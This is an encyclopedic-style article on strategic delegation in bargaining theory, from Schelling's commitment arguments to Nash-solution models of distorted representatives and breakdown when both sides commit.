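# Strategic delegation to uncompromising representatives in bargaining

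## What is gained by sending someone who will not compromise?

Strategic delegation means choosing a representative whose aims differ from one's own, or giving a representative orders one would not follow oneself, in order to change how the other side in a negotiation behaves. The principal is the person, group or state with the stake in the outcome, and the representative is the person or system that bargains for the principal. Much of the economic work on the subject goes back to Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). The central difficulty is that a principal can do better by sending someone who concedes less than the principal would, but if both sides do this, they may lose a deal that both wanted.

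Suppose two sides have 100 to divide, and get nothing unless they agree on a division. Each side's reservation value, the worst deal it would accept rather than have no agreement, is then zero or just above it. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no agreement, which here is every split that gives each of them something. The surplus, the total gain from agreement over no agreement, is the whole 100. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes the same situation using a house sale. The seller would accept as little as £50,000 and the buyer would pay up to £70,000, so they are bargaining over a surplus of £20,000. If neither is in more of a hurry than the other, he expects them to settle at about £60,000, which corresponds to a 50–50 division of the 100.

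Now the first principal sends a representative with irrevocable orders to accept no less than 70, and the second principal, who is bargaining for himself, knows this. Even if he thinks the demand outrageous, his choice is between 30 and nothing, so he does best to take 30. The first principal gains 20 over an even split without better arguments or a better alternative. If he had come in person, he would have accepted 50, or 40 if pressed, and the second principal would have known that.

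Suppose the second side also sends a representative, with equally irrevocable orders to bring back at least 40. That demand is modest, at less than half, but 70 and 40 add up to 110, so no split satisfies both representatives and both sides get nothing. This outcome is called breakdown, meaning that bargaining ends without agreement although some deal would have left both principals better off. The bargaining range between the principals is unchanged, but there is no overlap between what their representatives may accept.

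### Why inability to concede can be an advantage

Schelling observes that a bargaining range has no natural stopping point. At any point inside it, at least one side would concede a little more rather than lose the deal, and if both know the limits of the range, the other side knows this. Each side therefore concedes when it expects the other not to, and the outcome depends on what each thinks the other expects. Announcing that one will not concede does little to change these expectations, since a sensible person would still concede if the deal were about to be lost.

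Schelling's solution is to make the announcement true. He writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices that can be undone only at a loss, or not at all. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would walk away from it, and the seller can only sell to him at $16,000 or not sell to him.

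The size of the penalty matters. With a forfeit of $3,000, the buyer would still come out ahead at any price below $17,000, and a seller who works this out will hold out for nearly that much. Any forfeit under $4,000 leaves the seller room to do this. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for Schelling's Nobel prize, makes the general point that commitments will not win large concessions if they carry only a small penalty for reversal.

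Bets of this kind are rare, and a representative can do the same job. In another version of the story, a board of directors has authorized its agent to buy at $16,000 and not a cent more, and the board cannot meet again for months. If the seller learns all this before committing to a price of his own, the buyer's side gets the house at $16,000. The seller does have to learn it, though. A seller who takes the agent for an ordinary haggler will wait for a better offer that cannot come, and the directors will have surrendered their flexibility for nothing. (Whether hidden instructions can have any effect at all is a harder question than it looks.)

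The representative must also lack the authority to give way, and so must anyone whom the other side can reach. Schelling noted this weakness in his own example of the bet. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The seller would then be negotiating with the third party instead of the buyer. An order to a representative has the same weakness if he can telephone the principal, because the other side can refuse his terms and wait for him to call. Many of Schelling's examples therefore involve people who cannot communicate, such as a board that will not reconvene or a messenger whose employer is too far away to answer in time. In one example, union officials remove their own ability to give way by stirring up their members before a wage negotiation, until accepting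 less than $2 would mean losing control of the members or losing their own positions.

### A representative with other motives

Instead of ordering a representative not to concede, a bargainer can send one who is free to concede but does not want to. Schelling's example in the 1956 essay is car insurance. A private citizen's threat to sue over a dented car is not very convincing, since a lawsuit would be more trouble than it is worth. His insurance company's threat is believable because the company will deal with thousands of later accidents and has a reputation to protect. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives other examples, such as extortionists who leave the collecting to thugs and sadists. Schelling concludes that a reasonable person may have good reason to pick an unreasonable agent.

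The representative need not be fierce or mad, however, and a small game in the book shows why. Column moves first and picks left or right. Row sees the choice, then picks top or bottom. If Column picks left, Row will pick top, which gives Row 5 rather than 0 and gives Column 3. If Column picks right, Row will pick bottom, which gives Row 1 rather than 0 and gives Column 5. Column can foresee both responses, so Column picks right and Row gets 1.

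Row then irreversibly hands his move to a third person with a small stake of his own. If Column has gone left, that person gets 2 from top and 1 from bottom. If Column has gone right, he gets 1 from top and 0 from bottom. He will therefore play top whatever Column has done. Column can now get 3 by going left or 2 by going right, so he goes left and Row collects 5. Even if Row has to pay the third person's 2 out of his own winnings, he keeps 3, more than the 1 he would have got by playing sensibly himself. Row gains only because the third person never has an incentive to give in.

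How much real bargaining works like this is a separate question. Schelling argued from cases rather than data. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, rather than the book itself, and then continually saw it confirmed during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. Theorists took up the idea enthusiastically. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling’s Strategy of Conflict*, credits *The Strategy of Conflict* with a decisive influence on the game theory of the following decades, because its examples depended on who knew what and who moved when, which the models of the 1950s mostly left out. The sharpest objection came from students of diplomacy. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) charges that microeconomics and an American Cold War outlook constrained Schelling's thinking,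 and that he misdescribed the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam that he cited in support of his approach.

That objection weakens the claim that great powers actually prevail in this way, but a second principal who prefers 30 to nothing would still accept 30 when those are the only choices. Not everyone has that preference, and Schelling acknowledged that the buyer's bet works "unless the seller is enraged and withholds the house in sheer spite". A person who would rather have nothing than the smaller share of a 70–30 split has, in effect, a reservation value above 30. If the second principal is such a person, the first principal's order to accept no less than 70 leads to breakdown even when only one side has sent an uncompromising representative.

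### Three kinds of hardness

"Tough" covers several different things in a negotiator, and they do not have the same consequences.

One way to be hard is to have a higher reservation value, as do the representative with orders to take no less than 70 and the buyer after his bet. A high reservation value can also be genuine, as when the seller of a house has a firm offer from somebody else. Muthoo warns that such an offer does not always help. If the two sides would have settled at £60,000 anyway, a rival offer of £62,000 raises the price to £62,000, but one of £59,000 has no effect, because the seller would not carry out a threat to leave for a worse price. By the same reasoning, a representative with a minimum of 40, facing an ordinary opponent, should get the same 50 as one with no minimum. The minimum helps only when it is above what the principal would have got without it, and each further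 increase rules out more deals.

A representative who has exactly the same reservation value as the principal can still be more willing to risk a breakdown in the talks. Suppose that holding out for 60 instead of settling at 50 carries some risk that the other side leaves. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount will hold out as long as the risk is below one in six, since five-sixths of 60 is 50. Someone more cautious, whose satisfaction grows only with the square root of the sum (a common textbook model of risk aversion), will settle once the risk passes about 9 per cent. Muthoo explains that the bolder party gets more because the cautious one is more eager to close before something goes wrong, and the bolder party exploits that eagerness. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, models this with players who each choose a level of toughness, where more toughness always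 means more risk of breakdown. Two identical players split the pie evenly, but if one is more risk-averse, that one gets less.

A fearless representative does not shrink the range of possible agreements, because he would still take 10 if 10 were the most he could get. The other side therefore faces worse odds, but never a plain choice between 30 and nothing. When talks fail, they fail through bad luck or misjudgement, not because the two mandates were incompatible from the start.

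A representative can also refuse to trade one issue for another, whatever is offered in return. Schelling gives an example in which this helps greatly. Two projects each cost 3 to carry out, and each is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Only one party can do each project, and neither can pay the other. If the projects are negotiated separately, A will do neither, since 2 is less than 3. B therefore does both and gains 2 in total, while A gains 4 at no cost. But if B can link the projects and credibly threatens to drop both unless A does one, A will agree, because it still gains 4 at a cost of 3. A's net gain falls from 4 to 1 and B's rises from 2 to 5. A would therefore benefit from sending a representative with no authority to discuss the two projects together.

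The same refusal can also destroy a deal. Two neighbours each think it worth 8 hours a week of their time to have a scout troop, but running it takes one man 10 hours, so neither will do it alone. If one runs the troop and the other does 5 hours of gardening for him in return, each is 3 hours better off. If either man refuses to exchange scouting for gardening, there is no troop. A large enough concession on another issue may still satisfy someone with a high reservation value, but it will not move someone who refuses to trade one issue for another. People who hold a value sacred refuse in this way, since they will not exchange it for money or other ordinary goods. Their position may also be easier to believe than a bare number. Schelling remarks that hardly anyone could be credibly immovable at a wage of $2.07½, but that a union can hold firm on a principle, such as cost-of-living increases,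 that happens to produce that figure.

### Other reasons to send a representative

Most people who hire a lawyer or an estate agent want someone with more skill or more time, not someone less willing to compromise. A rough test is to ask whether the principal would be content to send a copy of himself who had more time and was good at haggling. If so, the delegation is ordinary. In strategic delegation the copy would be useless, because it would give way at the same point as the principal.

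Cai and Cont (2000), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, point out that the two motives for delegation produced two literatures with little contact between them. One is about how to stop a hired representative from shirking or exploiting what only he knows. The other, following Schelling, is about how the representative's contract affects a third party. A seller who hires an intermediary faces both problems, and they can conflict. An estate agent selling Muthoo's house on a 3 per cent commission is an example. At £50,000 the seller gains nothing and the agent earns £1,500. At £69,000 the seller gains £19,000 and the agent earns £2,070. The agent gets £1,500 for selling even at the low price and only £570 more for getting the high one, so he will press for agreement. Schelling noted that bargaining changes character when the negotiators depend more on reaching a deal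 than on its terms. An expert paid this way may well bargain less firmly than the person who hired him.

The two motives are also hard to tell apart from results alone. *Strategic delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether the delegate was optional or compulsory, even though the delegate could not serve as a commitment device. So a principal may do better through a representative for reasons other than Schelling's. The motives are even harder to distinguish outside the laboratory. Schelling conceded that an observer can seldom say with confidence whether a negotiator who visibly cannot retreat planned it that way, felt his way into it, or got stuck there by accident.

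## How hard a representative should a principal choose, and who loses?

Schelling's examples show that a principal can gain by sending someone harder than themselves, but not how much harder that person should be or who loses when the other side does the same. Calculating this requires a rule that predicts which deal two given representatives will reach, and most of the theory uses one that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The theory also assumes that each side can see what the other's representative wants. *Strategic Delegation and Centralised Climate Policy* (2017), a working paper on emission permits, defends that assumption for politics by arguing that senior delegates usually have well-known agendas, but the assumption is less obviously true of a hired lawyer.

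### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash's rule selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over breakdown. When two people who value money in proportion to its amount divide 100, an even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, while 70–30 gives only 2,100. Under this rule, a small shift from the chosen deal towards one side would raise that side's gain by the same percentage as it lowered the other's.

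Nash derived the product rule from four conditions. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) explains that it is the only rule that meets all four. First, the negotiators never settle on one deal when another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. Second, two sides in identical positions get identical results. Third, the units of satisfaction make no difference, so doubling all of one side's figures does not change the deal. Fourth, the choice stays the same if some of the deals that nobody chose become unavailable. Critics have mostly attacked this last condition. A model in which two people take turns making offers provides separate support for the rule, because their agreement approaches Nash's as both become very patient.

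The first condition, that representatives always reach a deal if any deal suits them both, matters most for delegation, though some game theorists dispute it. If it holds, any loss to the principals must come from what the representatives want rather than from clumsy bargaining.

### Sending someone who fears breakdown less

Two sides bargain over a surplus of 1. The first side's satisfaction from a share x is x^a, the second side's from the rest is (1 − x)^b, and both get zero if bargaining breaks down. Someone with an exponent of 1 is risk-neutral, meaning they value a certain half of the surplus as much as a coin toss for all of it. Someone with an exponent of 0.5 is more cautious and values a certain quarter as much as that coin toss.

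The Nash solution maximises x^a × (1 − x)^b. Raising x by 1 per cent raises x^a by about a per cent, so the percentages balance when a/x = b/(1 − x). This gives

x = a / (a + b).

A principal with an exponent of 0.5 who bargains in person against a risk-neutral opponent therefore gets 0.5/1.5, or a third. If she sends a risk-neutral representative instead, she gets half, and her opponent loses the sixth that she gains.

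If both principals have an exponent of 0.5, they split evenly when they bargain in person. If only one sends a risk-neutral representative, that principal gets two-thirds. If both do, each gets half again and loses only the representative's fee. Neither has reason to stop, though, because a principal who alone went back to bargaining in person would get a third.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved the general result for people who misreport their own attitude to risk. Sending a representative who really is risk-neutral has the same effect without any misreporting. Kıbrıs illustrates the result with a country negotiating to join the European Union, where the two sides must agree a tariff between 0 and 1 and the candidate country wants a high one. Acting risk-neutral is the candidate's better choice whatever the Union does, since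 it gets a tariff of about 0.66 instead of 0.5 if the Union acts cautiously, and 0.5 instead of 0.33 if the Union acts risk-neutral too. Caution also hurts under a well-known alternative to Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Under that rule, a cautious candidate facing a risk-neutral Union gets 0.38, still less than half.

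With several goods to divide, a bargainer can also misstate which goods she cares about, and no single misstatement is best against every opponent. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that when both sides misreport, the possible outcomes include any allocation they could reach by starting with half of each good and trading at market prices according to their true tastes. This holds under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Such trade continues until no further swap would benefit both sides, so here too the distortion need not waste anything.

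These results are comforting partly because Crawford and Varian let people claim any degree of caution but not a taste for gambling, so nobody could claim an exponent above 1. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, saw no reason why someone willing to misreport should stop there, and removed the limit. He assumed that a coin toss decides who gets everything when the claims are so extreme that Nash's rule no longer applies.

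Without the limit, a representative's fearlessness starts to resemble a minimum demand. Suppose a representative considers a certain three-quarters no better than a coin toss for everything. Sobel discovered that the Nash solution always gives each representative at least as much satisfaction as that coin toss would, so this one must get at least three-quarters. In Gómez's example, the principals' true exponents are in effect 0.5 and 1. If neither may claim to enjoy risk, they split evenly. If both may, the cautious principal can end up with anything from a quarter to a half, and whoever commits first chooses the point in that range. If both claims are too greedy, the coin toss decides. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, reports that Dallas Burtraw had reached a similar conclusion in 1992, that a broader set of permitted preferences produces many equilibria. An equilibrium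 is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

The model's many equilibria weaken its prediction, so Burtraw (1993), in *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation*, narrowed them down by assuming that principals communicate their instructions imperfectly. Representatives then sometimes fail to agree, a possibility the pure Nash calculation leaves out, and the dispute goes to arbitration or something like it. Using numerical methods, Burtraw found a single equilibrium, in which caution still puts a bargainer at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than before. As the errors in communication shrink towards zero, one of the many equilibria survives.

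### Giving the representative a higher minimum

Now let both representatives be risk-neutral, and give each a minimum, d1 and d2, which he regards as no better than breakdown. Only what he gets above the minimum counts as a gain. The Nash solution maximises (x − d1)(1 − x − d2), so the representatives in effect set both minimums aside and split the remainder evenly. The first side gets

d1 + (1 − d1 − d2)/2 = (1 + d1 − d2)/2.

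A representative with a minimum of 0.4 gets 0.7 against an opponent with no minimum. He is as content with failure as with 0.4, so the other side must offer him a good deal more than 0.4 before he has much to lose. If he merely lacked permission to sign below 0.4, he would still settle at 0.5, as Muthoo's reasoning about house sales implied.

A contract can produce that attitude. Suppose the principal pays a representative 5 per cent of whatever he brings back, and a fixed 0.03 if the talks fail. The representative then earns as much from failure as from a deal at 0.6, so he will accept no less than 0.6 and will settle at 0.8 against an ordinary opponent. After paying him 0.04, the principal keeps 0.76. Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, analysed contracts of this form and found that the best one pays the representative a small share of any deal and a high reward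 if the talks fail. The optimal contract does not depend on the representative's bargaining skill.

A principal gains 0.05 for each 0.1 it adds to its representative's minimum, as long as something remains to divide. If both principals choose 0.4, they again split evenly, but their representatives have only 0.2 left to bargain over. Either principal could still gain by raising its minimum, until the two minimums add up to exactly 1. Each side then receives only its minimum. A principal that raised its minimum further would cause breakdown, and one that lowered it would lose half of the reduction.

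Minimums of 0.5 and 0.5 meet this condition, but so do 0.9 and 0.1. The formula does not determine which pair will come about, which is why Schelling cared so much about who commits first. Whichever of the two kinds of minimum the representatives have, the most profitable choice against an opponent's minimum of d2 is 1 − d2.

In another, worse equilibrium, both principals demand everything and get nothing. Neither can gain by relenting alone, because her opponent still insists on the whole surplus. Rasmusen (1999), in *Bargaining*, describes a simple game with the same problem, in which two players simultaneously name shares of a pie and get nothing if the shares add up to more than the pie. Minimums of 0.7 and 0.7 also cause breakdown, but they are not an equilibrium, because either principal would do better to drop to 0.3. It is hard to see why thoughtful people would keep demanding everything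 when they would lose nothing by asking for less, though they have no incentive to change either.

High minimums therefore do the principals no harm if they add up to no more than the surplus, but if they add up to more, the principals lose the whole deal. With minimums of 0.5 on each side, a deal that turned out to be worth 0.95 instead of 1 would collapse, although both principals would gladly have taken 0.475. Uncertainty about the surplus, or about whether the other side's commitment will hold, makes such failures likely.

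### Sending someone who undervalues a shared project

So far the thing being divided has had a fixed size, but negotiators often decide the size as well. Suppose two towns on the same river are considering an embankment. An embankment of size g costs g²/2 and is worth g to each town. The towns can split the cost however they like, and if they don't agree, they build nothing.

Each town sends a representative who values the embankment at t1 or t2 per unit. An honest representative would value it at 1.

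1. The representatives see a combined benefit of (t1 + t2)g. One more unit costs about g, so they build until g = t1 + t2. Call this total T.
2. Their surplus, as they see it, is T × T − T²/2 = T²/2. They split it evenly, so each comes away with T²/4.
3. The first representative thinks the embankment is worth t1 × T to his town. To be left with T²/4, he agrees to pay t1 × T − T²/4.
4. The embankment is really worth T to the town. Its true net gain is therefore (1 − t1)T + T²/4.

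The first term is the benefit that the representative did not notice and so did not pay for. Lowering t1 increases the unnoticed share but makes the embankment smaller. The two effects balance when 1 − t1 = T/2, or t1 = (2 − t2)/3. Against an honest opponent (t2 = 1), the best choice is 1/3. If both towns choose their best reply to each other, both choose 1/2.

| Values of the two representatives | Size of embankment | Payments | True net gains |
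|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1/3 and 1 | 1.33 | 0 and 0.89 | 1.33 and 0.44 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

If the first town sends a representative who values the embankment at 1/3, it pays nothing. Its surplus rises by 0.33, but the other town's falls by 0.56, a net loss that arises because the embankment is now too small. The second town can respond by sending someone who values the embankment at 5/9, which raises its own surplus from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts the first town's from 1.33 to 0.79. If the towns keep adjusting in this way, they end up with representatives at 1/2 each, an embankment half the original size, and three-quarters of the original surplus.

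The damage comes from what the two representatives agree to build. They agree readily and neither regrets the result, so counting failed negotiations would not reveal the problem.

A town that could give its representative any instruction would tell them to value the embankment honestly and insist on a high minimum, rather than undervalue it. Against an honest opponent, the two sides would still build the embankment at full size, and the town could claim nearly all of the surplus of 2. Choosing a representative who undervalues the project makes more sense when a principal has to pick a person and accept the tastes that person already has.

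In *Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones 1989), two principals each choose a negotiator, and the negotiators then divide two private goods. In the leading case, both principals choose someone whose tastes differ from their own, unless the principals' tastes are identical. One principal may gain at the other's expense, but often both do worse than if they had bargained in person, and Segendorff adds that they can never both gain in this model. The likely reason, as with the embankment, is that the bargain is efficient for the negotiators' tastes, which differ from their principals'. This result is gloomier than Sobel's, which included a good outcome among the possibilities.

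Wage bargaining can have this structure too, because the parties decide how many people to employ as well as how to share the proceeds. Chatterjee and Saha (2013) found in *Bilateral delegation in wage and employment bargaining in monopoly* that when both sides delegate, the surplus shrinks so much that they cannot both gain. A party's payoff can even fall as its own bargaining power rises.

### Who decides after breakdown?

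If the talks fail, the towns build nothing, but governments negotiating over pollution can still cut emissions on their own. It then matters who decides how much each government cuts. Segendorff's thesis contains two papers on this.

In the first, each of two nations has one unit of resources to divide between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as lower carbon dioxide emissions. Citizens differ in a taste parameter θ between 0 and 1. A citizen's satisfaction is θ × ln(1 − x) plus the two nations' combined contributions to the public good, where x is her own nation's contribution. Acting alone, she would choose x = 1 − θ, so a citizen with θ = 0.2 would contribute 0.8. Each principal appoints a citizen to bargain for the nation and pays her a flat wage.

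Segendorff compared two degrees of authority. Under weak delegation, representatives who fail to agree go home and the principals decide what each nation contributes. Under strong delegation the representatives decide that as well, and the principals cannot step in. This is the outcome when both principals have a taste of 0.2:

| Arrangement | Representatives' taste | Contribution per nation | Each principal's satisfaction |
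|---|---|---|---|
| Principals bargain in person | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.3395 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.3268 |
| No bargaining | none sent | 0.80 | 1.2781 |
| Strong delegation | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.2227 |

Under weak delegation, the principals keep about four-fifths of what they would have gained by bargaining in person. They can never do worse than they would without talks, because either of them could bargain herself and get a deal she prefers to breakdown. Both still send someone a little less interested in the public good, because an agreement requires each nation to contribute more than it would alone, and a reluctant representative reduces that burden.

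Strong delegation gives the principals a much stronger reason to distort their choice of representative. A representative who cares little about the public good would contribute little if the talks failed. The other side's representative knows this, so he concedes more to avoid a breakdown. Caring little also makes a representative a more cautious bargainer, which by itself would weaken him, but in Segendorff's model the threat of a low contribution matters more. Both principals therefore send representatives with a taste of 0.5, who would each contribute only 0.5 if the talks failed. A treaty at 0.75 is better than that for the representatives, but it is worse for their principals than having no treaty, because each nation would have contributed 0.8 without any talks.

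*Delegation of Bargaining and Power* (Segendorff, 1998) lets the principals choose how much power their representatives have if bargaining breaks down, from none to all. Whatever the other side does, each principal's best choice is to send someone who cares less for the public good than she does and to give him all the power. Giving such a representative more power worsens the other side's fallback, so withholding any would weaken the threat. In a variant where the principals fix the powers first, as in a constitution, and choose the representatives afterwards, they still choose people who care less than they do, and at least one principal is worse off than if both had bargained in person.

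Delegation can hurt both principals or only one. With tastes of 0.3 and 0.2, the principals send representatives with tastes of 0.69 and 0.58, and both do worse than with no talks. If the second principal's taste is instead 0.9, she hardly cares about the public good, and she has little room to choose someone more indifferent because the highest taste among citizens is 1. The first principal, whose taste is still 0.3, sends a representative with a taste of 0.7 and ends up better off than if both had bargained in person, while the second does worse than with no talks. Gómez noticed a similar effect with attitudes to risk. When nobody may claim to enjoy gambling, delegation helps the more cautious side, because the bolder side has little room to exaggerate its willingness to take risks.

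Segendorff acknowledges that the results depend partly on the particular satisfaction formula. They also depend on the flat wage. He cites 1991 work by Fershtman, Judd and Kalai in which principals design their representatives' pay and can choose contracts that make any cooperative outcome the only equilibrium. A voter choosing a president, or a prime minister appointing a negotiator from the cabinet, rarely has that option. The strong form also requires that the principal really cannot take the decision back. Segendorff's example is a public that could overturn a president's policy only through mass demonstrations and a political crisis, which would harm the public more than overturning the policy would help it. Both principals would gain by agreeing to limit their representatives' powers, but Segendorff leaves open what political rules would get them to do so.

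## When do two uncompromising sides fail to agree?

If two principals each insist on 70 of 100, they get nothing, but either would have asked for less if it had known the other's minimum. So it is not obvious why rational parties ever fail to reach a deal that both want. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle. Wars and strikes are costly to everyone involved, so some settlement would have left both sides better off. Powell divides the usual explanations into informational problems and commitment problems. In that literature, a commitment problem usually means that a side cannot credibly promise to honour a deal later. In the models below, bargaining fails for nearly the opposite reason, because both sides can bind themselves or appear to have done so.

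### Committing without seeing the other side's choice

Suppose two principals must divide 100. Each either binds its representative to demand 80 or leaves him flexible, without seeing the other's choice. Two flexible representatives split the 100 equally. A flexible representative facing a committed one takes 20, and two committed ones get nothing.

Against a flexible opponent, committing brings 80 instead of 50. Against a committed opponent, it brings 0 instead of 20. There are therefore two equilibria in which one side commits and the other gives way, but if the principals are in identical positions and cannot talk, nothing tells them which should do which. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with the same probability p, and the two choices must pay equally well, or nobody would be willing to mix them:

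80(1 − p) = 20p + 50(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.6, so both sides commit in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of disputes, and those disputes end without agreement. Each principal expects to get 80 × 0.4 = 32, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

This can happen without any principal choosing at random. In a large population where fewer than 60% of principals commit, those who commit do better than those who stay flexible, so more will commit. Above 60%, staying flexible is better.

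The size of the demand matters a great deal. For a demand of D, the same calculation gives p = (D − 50)/50.

| Demand | Chance that each side commits | Disputes that break down | Each side expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Greedier demands make commitment more common because a flexible side that faces a demand of 90 gets only 10, so it has little to lose by making the same demand itself.

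If one side commits first and the other sees it in time, the second side accepts 20 and they reach agreement. Together they get 100 instead of an expected 64, but the second side gets less than the 32 it could expect when neither could see the other's choice. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit quickly, and if each commits before learning that the other has, they are back in the simultaneous game.

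Learning of the other side's commitment can also help the two sides agree only if it changes what the person who learns of it does. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which both the person proposing a division and the person responding to it could commit. Responders made much the same commitments whether or not they first learned of the proposer's.

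### Commitments that may not hold

So far we have assumed that commitments always hold. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) studies commitments that can be abandoned. Both sides announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. If neither backs down, there is no deal. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises Crawford's surprising result that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement, even when large losses from backing down are unlikely.

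A simplified version of the 80–20 game shows why they are not. Suppose an attempt to commit holds with probability q, and otherwise the representative turns out to be flexible, at no cost. A failed attempt changes nothing, so a principal need only consider the cases where its own attempt holds. If the other side also attempts to commit, its commitment holds with probability q, so the comparison is the same as before with q in place of p. Attempting to commit is better whenever q is below 0.6.

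At q = 0.5, both sides attempt to commit every time, 25% of disputes break down and each side expects 37.5. At q = 0.3, only 9% break down. Unreliable commitments cause fewer breakdowns than reliable ones can, but they also eliminate the two equilibria in which one side gave way, which were the only outcomes with no breakdowns. Giving way is no longer the best reply to an opponent whose commitment will probably fail.

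Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, reached a bleaker conclusion by letting the parties choose their own demands and attaching a small cost to each commitment. The previous section described many equilibria in which the two minimums added up to exactly the surplus, including an even split. A small cost eliminates all of them. If one side has committed to 50, the other gets the remaining 50 without committing, so it stays flexible to avoid the cost. The first side can then commit to nearly everything. Two outcomes without conflict remain, and in each, one party takes the whole surplus.

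The symmetric equilibrium is bad for both sides. Suppose a commitment costs 1, the only sensible demand is 100, and each side commits with probability p. Committing yields an expected 100(1 − p) − 1 and staying flexible yields 50(1 − p). The two are equal in equilibrium, so p = 0.98. Both sides commit in about 96% of disputes, which then break down, and each side's expected payoff is 1. Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that the only viable alternative to costly conflict is a relationship in which one party has nearly all the authority.

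Their 2008 article adds the chance that an attempt to commit fails. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, a later paper that builds on it, explains that aggressive and incompatible attempts may be unavoidable if the parties can commit only before the talks and the attempts are not certain to succeed. With a demand of 100, the table's threshold for q rises to 1, so any doubt about the other side's commitment makes an attempt worthwhile, provided the cost is small. Both sides then attempt to commit, and the deal fails if both commitments hold, which happens with probability q². If each commitment holds 90% of the time, the deal fails 81% of the time.

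People in the laboratory have done much better than this. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could commit, a purely self-interested responder would have demanded 10 euros, but responders asked for about half or slightly more. When both could commit at once, their demands clustered even more tightly around half, and pairs lost almost no money in the late rounds. Without commitments, some pairs still failed to agree in those rounds. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern.

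Commitments in this experiment were free and never failed, so it left out the two features that make an even split break down in Ellingsen and Miettinen's models. It does show a weakness in the 80–20 example, which allows only a greedy commitment. If a principal commits to demanding exactly half, an opponent who demands 80 gets nothing, and many people seem to discover this commitment on their own.

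### Backing down at a price

All of these models end the talks at the first clash, but most negotiators can meet again. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) lets them do so indefinitely. In each period, both sides demand a share. If the demands are incompatible, each side either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has left for it. Accepting carries a penalty that grows with the gap between what a side demanded and what it accepts. If both stick, they lose some value through delay and begin again with new demands, and neither is penalized for dropping its old one.

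A very unequal split cannot last, because the favoured side would rather concede a small amount than wait. Suppose each side incurs a penalty of 1 for every unit it concedes, a period's delay reduces the value by 10%, and the two are about to agree on 100–0. The side with nothing asks for 4 instead. If the other side accepts, it keeps 96 and incurs a penalty of 4, which leaves 92, more than the 90 it could hope for next period. The side asking for 4 would be left with nothing and a penalty if it conceded, so it can hold firm, and the other side gives in.

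The outcome then depends on whether the two can abandon a plan that is bad for both. Dutta assumes that negotiators who know each other well can, so they will not go through a wasteful stretch of talks if they would settle sensibly at some other point in the same game. Game theorists call such an equilibrium renegotiation-proof, and in it the two sides agree at once. If both are equally patient and have a penalty rate of k, the ratio of their shares must lie between k/(1 + k) and (1 + k)/k. Each side's share can then be anywhere from a third to two-thirds when k is 1, but only from about 47% to 53% when k is 9. If both rates become very large but one side's remains twice the other's, that side gets two-thirds. This confirms Schelling's claim that it can help to be the one who finds it harder to retreat.

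Strangers may take longer to agree. Dutta also finds equilibria in which both sides make incompatible demands for several periods, starting with the most extreme, before reaching a deal they both foresaw. The delay is limited because a distant deal is worth little today, so eventually either side could win an immediate concession by asking for somewhat less. If behaviour can depend on the date but not on past demands, the longest possible delay is 3 periods at a penalty rate of 1 and 16 periods at a rate of 9. After 16 periods, less than a fifth of the original value is left. High penalties therefore lead familiar negotiators to nearly equal terms, but strangers can lose most of the value through delay.

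The crucial assumption is that a side can lower its demand between rounds without penalty. Dutta gives the example of talks between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters from 1985 to 1988. Canada's public claim to sovereignty at first left its negotiators little room to compromise, but in a later round they in effect backed down by avoiding the subject. A representative whose orders last for months cannot do this. If conceding is impossible even within a round, Dutta's game becomes one in which both sides can demand everything forever.

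Dutta's main disagreement with Ellingsen and Miettinen is about where commitment comes from. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's models, chance alone determines whether a side stays committed, regardless of what the other side offers. This assumption seems right for a messenger who cannot be reached but wrong for a politician who fears the voters, since voters will presumably punish a large concession more than a small one.

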